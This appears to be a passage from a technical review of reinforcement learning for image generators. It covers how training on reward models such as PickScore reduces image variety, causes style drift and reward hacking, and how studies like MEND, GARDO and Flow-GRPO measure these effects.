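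Training on this score can also produce reward hacking. When Khanuja and colleagues trained the prompt writer for FLUX.2-klein on variety alone, the TPIPS score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but VQAScore fell from 0.865 to 0.228. The images varied mostly because they no longer showed what the prompt described. Researchers who trained an image generator to raise this score would need to check the result with another measure, preferably human ratings.

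### Coverage of cultures

A generator can score well on entropy and still lack whole categories, because entropy counts only the listed answers. It can also score badly while producing every listed category. In the example with 85% daylight, a sample of 100 images would cover all four types of lighting about 98% of the time, but a sample of four would show only daylight 52% of the time.

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures how well generators represent cultures. Its benchmark has 300 items from 64 countries, with 50 in each of six areas: food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. The study adds information about each item to the prompt step by step to see how the images change. For example, given only the name "banku", a type of dumpling from Ghana, a generator drew a bank. Given the name and the country, it drew a man. When the prompt added that banku is a dumpling,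 it drew something closer, though a Ghanaian viewer would still see a generic dumpling.

Variety scores for broad categories can mislead. Food varies so much that a generator can look varied on it while drawing only well-known dishes, so Rege and colleagues compare narrower categories such as dumplings. Errors can also count as variety. When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for a jebena, a type of Ethiopian pottery, its images were diverse but didn't resemble pottery.

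They tested released systems, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. None of the reinforcement learning studies discussed so far reports cultural coverage before and after training. Average quality scores would probably not show a loss of coverage. If training left a generator unable to draw 15 of the 300 items and changed nothing else, coverage would fall by 5 percentage points, but a general prompt set like DrawBench might not include any of the 15.

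Image generators may also lack variety in poses and layouts before any reinforcement learning. Peng, Hariharan and Averbuch-Elor (2026) write in *Composing People Together* that FLUX's images of several people interacting tend to show a narrow range of poses, camera viewpoints and arrangements.

### Comparison with a frozen base model

Ban and colleagues detect photographic drift by comparing each image with the base model's image for the same prompt. The same comparison can reveal a house style if the images differ consistently over many prompts, since a difference on one prompt may come from the random seed.

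Suppose a judge picks the more photographic image from such pairs for 200 prompts. Without drift, the judge should choose the trained model's image about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A rate of 65% would be more than four standard errors above that, although any single choice might be wrong. Researchers can test the judge by giving it pairs in which both images come from the base model with different seeds, where it should have no preference.

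The method works for any property a judge can rank, such as gloss, darkness or the number of people. The researcher has to choose the property first, which Ban's team did by examining failures. Automatically comparing all the attributes on a list like GRADE's would cover more properties.

Comparing a trained model with its frozen base model shows only what changed in training. If FLUX.1-dev gives every princess a tiara and the trained version does too, the comparison shows no drift. Researchers need an absolute measure, such as entropy, to detect uniformity that the base model already had.

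### When people prefer the new style

A change of style could be an improvement. Ban's team found that its first-stage model had drifted toward a photographic style, yet Arena visitors still preferred it to the base model. An even spread isn't ideal either, since few people who ask for a cookie want round and square ones equally often. If most people like cinematic light, a generator that uses it by default may suit them better.

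The prompt settles some of these cases. In the Elsa Beskow example, the new style overrode the request, so Ban and colleagues count photographic drift as a fault only on prompts where it conflicts with the request. When they trained with their own preference model and ignored this restriction, the win rate against the base model fell from 63% to 56%, with a language model as the judge. With PickScore as the preference model, the restriction made almost no difference.

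Prompts that leave the style open are harder to evaluate, because votes on single images can favour a generator that serves people worse. Suppose 60% of users prefer cinematic pictures and 40% prefer illustrations. One generator always makes cinematic pictures, and another makes each kind half the time, at random. In votes between one image from each, the first generator wins 55% of the time if voters split evenly when both images are cinematic. If each generator instead returns four images and the user picks one, the first offers 60% of users a picture in their preferred style, while the second offers 94% of users at least one such picture.

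Users seem to want different things from the same prompt. Khanuja and colleagues showed people images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One wanted the laptops and camera angle to vary, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted different ethnicities. In their later study, 89% of participants found it more useful to ask for variations than to accept the default images, but they were testing a tool for requesting variations, which may have encouraged that answer.

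Researchers could distinguish preference from collapse by showing raters whole sets of images from the base and trained models, and asking which set they would rather choose from and how much a named attribute varies in each. If raters prefer the trained model's sets even after seeing that they are less varied, the loss of variety may be worth it. Repeated votes from the same people would also show whether the same raters consistently reject the new style. If 60% of voters prefer it on nearly every prompt and the other 40% nearly always reject it, the trained generator serves a large group badly, which the average vote would not reveal.

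Researchers can also test whether the trained generator still produces the old style, such as illustration, when the prompt names it. If its illustrations are as good as the base model's, training has changed only the default, and users can get the old style back by adding a few words to the prompt. If it returns photographs anyway, it has lost the ability to produce illustrations on request, which is a loss for users who want them even if most people prefer photographs.

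## How the measurements change over a long training run

Papers usually report held-out scores and diversity only for the final version of the trained generator. Researchers choose when to stop training, so these results depend on that choice as well as on the method. For example, the Janus-Pro generator's scores collapsed soon after step 1,200, which a table made at step 1,000 would have missed.

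### Comparing two runs fairly

After the same number of steps, one training method may have progressed further than another. Researchers can match the runs on steps, training reward or distance from the base model, and the choice can change the result of the comparison.

*MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that changes an image only when the gain in reward is large enough for the size of the change. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images and a reward model scores them. Images at or above a cap, which is at least the group's 75th percentile, stay as they are. For every other image, the method finds the direction of change that raises the score fastest and tries moves of three lengths, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. It accepts a move of length $d$ only if the gain in reward, counted up to the cap, exceeds $d^2/2\tau$, so a smaller $\tau$ requires a larger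 gain for the same distance. With $\tau = 0.225$, the value after 50 updates in one run, a move of 0.1 has to raise the reward by more than 0.022, and a move of 0.4 by more than 0.36. The generator then trains to reproduce the accepted moves.

To test this check, the study trained SD3.5-M on PickScore for 50 updates with and without it. It measured diversity as the mean DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt.

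| Rule for images below the cap | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| accept a move only if it is worth its length | 23.10 | 0.297 |
| always move by 0.2 | 23.45 | 0.260 |
| always move by 0.1 | 23.16 | 0.301 |

Saini and colleagues compare the first two rows and conclude that their rule preserves diversity, since variety is 0.037 higher with it, although PickScore is 0.35 lower. But always moving by 0.1 gives about the same PickScore and variety as the full rule. The remaining differences may be chance, because variety differed by 0.006 when the team ran another configuration twice. At equal reward, the check made no visible difference, probably because nearly all the moves that pass it have the shortest length, 0.1. The comparison at equal steps mostly showed that longer moves train faster.

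The amount of training in a step also varies between experiments. The team's main experiments use 1,152 images per step, while the test above uses 128. Two hundred steps of the test therefore use 25,600 images, less than a quarter of the 115,200 used in one hundred steps of the main experiments.

Matching on distance has a different weakness. The team measures distance with DreamSim, comparing the trained generator's image with the base model's image for the same prompt and starting noise. After 100 updates on PickScore, their generator was exactly as far from the base model as the one Liu and colleagues trained for about 4,000 updates with a KL penalty, and scored higher on five of six scorers. The main results table leaves out variety, which appears in an appendix. All three generators below use a guidance strength of 4.5.

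| Generator | Distance from base | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M (base model) | 0 | 22.35 | 0.325 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.313 | 23.52 | 0.202 |
| MEND, 100 updates | 0.313 | 23.70 | 0.144 |

MEND's generator has 29% less variety than Flow-GRPO's at the same distance from the base model. This is possible because the distance measures how far each image has moved, and two images can move equally far in the same direction or towards each other. If two images sit at 0 and 1 on a line and both move 0.3 to the right, they are still 1 apart. If each moves 0.3 towards the other, they end up 0.4 apart.

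The distance also depends on guidance strength. The same MEND network is 0.313 from the base model when both use guidance and 0.495 when neither does.

In Saini's measurement (the Flow-GRPO row), Liu and colleagues' generator has 38% less variety than the base model, with 95% intervals of 0.189 to 0.216 for the trained generator and 0.307 to 0.344 for the base model. This counts against Liu and colleagues' judgement, made from sample pictures, that the KL penalty maintains diversity under PickScore training, though the penalty may have prevented a complete collapse.

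Researchers can save checkpoints throughout training and plot diversity against reward for all of them, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one stopping point. Saini's team did this for its own method and DiffusionNFT. At equal diversity, its method's PickScore was at least 0.35 higher than DiffusionNFT's.

### The replicator model

*DiverseGRPO* includes a simple model of why variety should keep falling during training. Suppose the images for one prompt fall into types, such as portraits from the front and portraits from the side. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the images and has an average reward $\bar r_k$, then

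$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

A type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average reward. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, for competing variants within a population. If training continues long enough, only the type with the highest average reward remains.

If portraits from the front score 0.05 higher than portraits from the side, and each type starts as half of the images, the ratio of front views to side views grows as $e^{0.05t}$, where $t$ is time in arbitrary units.

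| Time | Share of the better type | Rise in mean reward | Chance that two images differ in type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 73% | 0.012 | 39% |
| 40 | 88% | 0.019 | 21% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.023 | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.025 | 1% |

After 60 time units, the better type makes up 95% of the images, but the mean reward has risen by only about 0.02. It can never rise by more than 0.025, which is half the reward gap between the types. A plot of the reward would show little change, even though one of the two types had almost disappeared.

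In this example, each further gain in reward reduces variety more than the last. When the better type makes up 75% of the images, reward has made half of its possible gain, and the chance that two images differ has fallen only from 50% to 37.5%. The second half of the gain removes the remaining three quarters of the variety.

A smaller score gap only delays the loss of variety. With a gap of 0.005, the higher-scoring type reaches 95% after 600 time units instead of 60. If people like both kinds of portrait equally but the scorer mistakenly rates the front view slightly higher, the side view still eventually disappears. Stable variety after 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence about what happens after 10,000.

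The equation leaves out several parts of real training:

- **Rescaling.** GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a small gap between the types may no longer delay the loss.
- **Clipping.** The clipping rule slows the change when advantages are large.
- **The KL penalty.** A penalty stops the better type before it reaches 100%.
- **Starting noise.** GARDO and DanceGRPO give every image in a group the same starting noise. If that noise determines whether a portrait is frontal, each group contains only one type and training can't compare the two.

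The network also uses the same weights for all images, so training can change every type at once, and it can produce new types that the equation does not include.

If the clusters match the two kinds of portrait, adding the DiverseGRPO bonus for small clusters to the equation lets both kinds survive. At the paper's weight of 0.7, the bonus balances the gap of 0.05 when the better kind makes up about 52.5% of the images. In the paper's training curves, variety still declines with the bonus, but much more slowly than in the Flow-GRPO baseline. Some of the loss may therefore occur inside clusters, where the bonus has no effect.

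The paper also follows one example through training, a rare side view of an elephant that the generator produced at step 720. The method gave it a higher reward, and the generator continued to make such images later.

### Two hundred updates on PickScore

Most of the loss of variety can happen early in training. Saini and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore for 200 of their small updates and evaluated it on DrawBench prompts 65 to 200, with two images per prompt. They left out the first 64 prompts because they had used them to design the method. The table also includes the base model at guidance 4.5, which they measured on the same prompts with five images each.

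| Version | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model, first row of the run | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.239 | 5.16 | 0.568 |
| base model, guidance 4.5 | 22.39 | 2.85 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 5.43 | 0.321 |
| update 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 0.81 | 0.262 | 6.15 | 0.271 |
| update 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.265 | 6.21 | 0.252 |
| update 150 | 23.65 | 3.31 | 0.99 | 0.266 | 6.28 | 0.240 |
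| update 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 1.04 | 0.270 | 6.22 | 0.238 |

Variety fell from 0.568 to 0.271 by update 50 and to 0.238 by update 200. About 90% of the fall and 80% of the gain in PickScore had happened by the first measurement, at update 50. Saini and colleagues write that diversity "declines slowly", which is true only after that point. Between updates 50 and 200, variety fell by another 12% while HPSv3 and ImageReward rose throughout.

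This is the opposite of the two-type example, where most of the loss came late. A real generator makes many types of image, and the clearly worse ones may disappear first, which would quickly raise the reward and lower variety. MEND also moves images instead of only making some of them more probable, so the replicator equation doesn't describe it closely.

The scores in the first row exactly match those the team reports elsewhere for the base model without guidance. SD3.5-M normally runs with guidance, so measuring from this row makes the changes look larger than most users would see. Guidance alone raises HPSv3 from −6.58 to 2.85 and lowers variety from 0.568 to 0.321. At update 200, the generator has 58% less variety than the unguided base model but 26% less than the guided one. Its gains in HPSv3 and ImageReward over the guided model are also much smaller, and its CLIP score is lower than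 the guided model's, at 0.270 against 0.284.

Two images per prompt give only one distance for each prompt, so the variety figures are fairly noisy. The fall from 0.271 to 0.238 is probably real, because it is more than five times the difference between the two launches mentioned earlier. The final drop, from 0.240 to 0.238, could easily be chance. HPSv3's rise from 2.93 to 3.34 could easily be chance too, because its 95% interval was 0.93 wide in a similar run with more prompts and images.

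The paper's HPSv3 results also conflict. According to a caption, HPSv3 peaks at update 60 of a 200-update PickScore run, but in the table it is highest at update 200. The caption and table may describe different runs or prompts. If HPSv3 did peak at update 60, its later decline was an early sign of reward hacking that doesn't appear in the table.

The run also used few images. After 100 of the large updates, another generator reached a PickScore of 24.12 without guidance on the same prompts, with a variety of 0.184. More training lowered variety further, so it would probably keep falling from the 0.238 measured at update 200.

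### When the held-out scores fall

The team's other long run trained on the Aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt.

| Version | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model, no guidance | 5.16 | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.239 | 0.568 |
| update 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −5.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | 0.200 |
| update 100 | 9.35 | 18.91 | −6.28 | −1.27 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
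| update 150 | 9.53 | 18.58 | −6.76 | −1.48 | 0.107 | 0.185 |
| update 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −6.71 | −1.56 | 0.099 | 0.192 |

The Aesthetic score rose from about 5.2 to 9.7, while the CLIP score fell by 59%, which suggests that the images lost most of their connection to the prompts. Saini and colleagues write that every other evaluator collapsed, but in their table the HPSv3 score ended only 0.13 below the base model's. It was above the base model's at updates 50 and 100, so anyone checking only HPSv3 at those points would have seen an improvement. HPSv3 may have had little room to fall, because the base model without guidance already scores very low on it.

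Variety hardly changed after update 50, but the other scores continued to fall, so a levelled-off variety curve does not mean that the damage has stopped.

Training on HPSv2.1 gave a less dramatic result. When the team continued that run from update 100 to update 200, HPSv2.1 rose further and HPSv3 fell. The problem showed up in HPSv3's scores even though HPSv3 shares some data with HPSv2.

In three of the team's four main runs, at least one held-out scorer fell clearly below its previous best before update 100. The team fixed the threshold for a clear decline before seeing the numbers. Stopping at the last update before the decline would have kept about 99% of the gain in the training reward for HPSv2.1, 89% for the CLIP score and 83% for ImageReward.

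The exception was the PickScore run, where no held-out scorer's scores declined but variety without guidance fell 65%, from 0.578 to 0.202. A stopping rule based only on image scores would have let training continue despite that loss.

Saini and colleagues also ran their method on a one-dimensional toy problem with three clusters of data and a learned reward that keeps rising beyond them. For the first 15 rounds, the method put at most 0.03% of its samples outside the data, while plain gradient ascent put 16% there. From round 16, the learned reward began to favor moves beyond the data, and by round 18 the method was doing worse than gradient ascent.

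### GARDO at 600 and 1,400 steps

He and colleagues report their text-rendering generator at two lengths of training.

| Measure | Base model | 600 steps | 1,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (training reward) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Aesthetic | 5.07 | 5.07 | 5.02 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 22.41 | 22.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CLIP score | 28.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
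| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 9.75 | 9.51 |
| Variety | 21.84 | 21.60 | 21.03 |

At 600 steps, every score was at or above the base model's, and variety was about 1% lower. By 1,400 steps, the GenEval, Aesthetic, PickScore and HPSv3 scores had fallen below the base model's, and variety was almost 4% lower. The method therefore passes the paper's own test for hacking at 600 steps but fails it at 1,400.

The changes are small, and the table has no margins of error. Of the seven measures other than text accuracy, six fell and one stayed level, which suggests a real decline. But they all come from the same images, so the six drops are not independent evidence.

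The way GARDO applies its penalty could allow a slow decline. The method replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator after at most 100 steps, so that the penalty doesn't hold back learning. Over 1,400 steps, this happens about 14 times or more. The penalty limits how far the generator moves between replacements, but not how far it moves in total. If the generator moved equally far in the same direction in each of 14 intervals, it would end up 14 times as far from the base model as after the first.

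### KL penalties and early stopping

Liu and colleagues write that a KL penalty "is not empirically equivalent to early stopping", which might also limit damage that builds up during training. They report that a run with a suitable penalty reaches the same high reward as one without it and preserves image quality, although it takes longer.

In the idealized setting of the replicator model, the two are equivalent. The solution of the equation is

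$$w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\, e^{\bar r_k t}$$

He and colleagues give the best possible distribution under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ as

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\tilde R$ the training reward. Both formulas multiply the original probability by an exponential of the reward, and they agree when $t = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1/60$, the better kind of portrait ends with 95% of the images, the same share that it reaches after 60 time units without a penalty. The penalty then holds the mixture there however long training continues, whereas early stopping requires someone to pick the right moment. (This $\beta$ is not on the same scale as Flow-GRPO's 0.04 and 0.01, because that method rescales the rewards and applies the penalty at every sampling step.)

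If the claim is right, the difference must come from something the idealized setting leaves out, probably the side effects of training updates. In the replicator model, two images with equal rewards always keep the same relative probability. In a real network, an update that improves counting can also blur backgrounds. Blurring brings no reward, so a penalty can reduce the blur without much loss of accuracy, while early stopping only limits how long it can build up.

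Flow-GRPO's results on its object task fit this explanation. The models trained with and without the penalty both reached a GenEval accuracy of 0.95, but the one with the penalty kept much better quality scores. This compares them at equal reward, but accuracy can't rise much higher, so the model without the penalty may have reached that level long before training ended and lost quality afterwards. It would be fairer to use its checkpoint from when it first reached that accuracy.

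GARDO's experiments with DiffusionNFT on GenEval come closer to a fair test, because they include a longer run with the penalty.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| no penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
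| KL penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

At equal steps, the version with the penalty looks much better but has learned much less of the task. After 1,200 steps, its accuracy is close to the other version's, and it still leads on every other measure in the table. Its HPSv3 score is 10.04 against 5.66, and the remaining difference in accuracy probably can't explain that gap. Its lead in variety is smaller, and both versions have lost more than a third of the base model's variety.

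The penalty also didn't stop the decline in quality. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, HPSv3 fell by 1.47 and ImageReward by 0.25, and the Aesthetic score, already below the base model's, fell further. With another 1,000 steps, the version with the penalty might have lost its remaining HPSv3 advantage over the base model.

For PickScore, the evidence that a KL penalty is better than a short run is weaker. Saini and colleagues trained one generator at guidance 4.5 for 100 updates without the penalty, and it scored nearly the same on PickScore as Flow-GRPO's generator, which was trained with the penalty for about 4,000 updates.

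| Generator | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, guidance in training, no penalty | 23.56 | 5.08 | 1.07 | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 23.52 | 7.04 | 1.27 | 0.202 |

The short run kept at least as much variety, but its held-out scores were lower. The two training methods differ in much more than the KL penalty, and MEND also restrains the generator by capping and penalizing distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping. Still, it shows that a KL penalty isn't necessary to keep this much variety at this reward.

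A possible reason is that the penalty is weakest in the early sampling steps, when the overall composition forms. *DiverseGRPO* points out that the penalty divides by the variance of the sampling noise, which is largest in those steps. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the factor $w_t$ in the penalty is proportional to $(1-t)/t$, so the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as much at $t = 0.1$, near the end of sampling, as at $t = 0.9$, near the start. A generator can therefore change its compositions with little penalty but is penalized heavily for changing fine detail, which would help to explain how Flow-GRPO's PickScore generator kept its image quality but lost 38% of its variety.

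To test the penalty directly, researchers could train the same generator with the same algorithm, with and without the penalty, and save checkpoints throughout both runs. They could then compare checkpoints with equal reward, using several seeds per prompt and the same guidance strength. If the penalty does more than slow training, the checkpoints trained with it should have better held-out scores or more variety at every level of reward, including the levels that the other run passes early.
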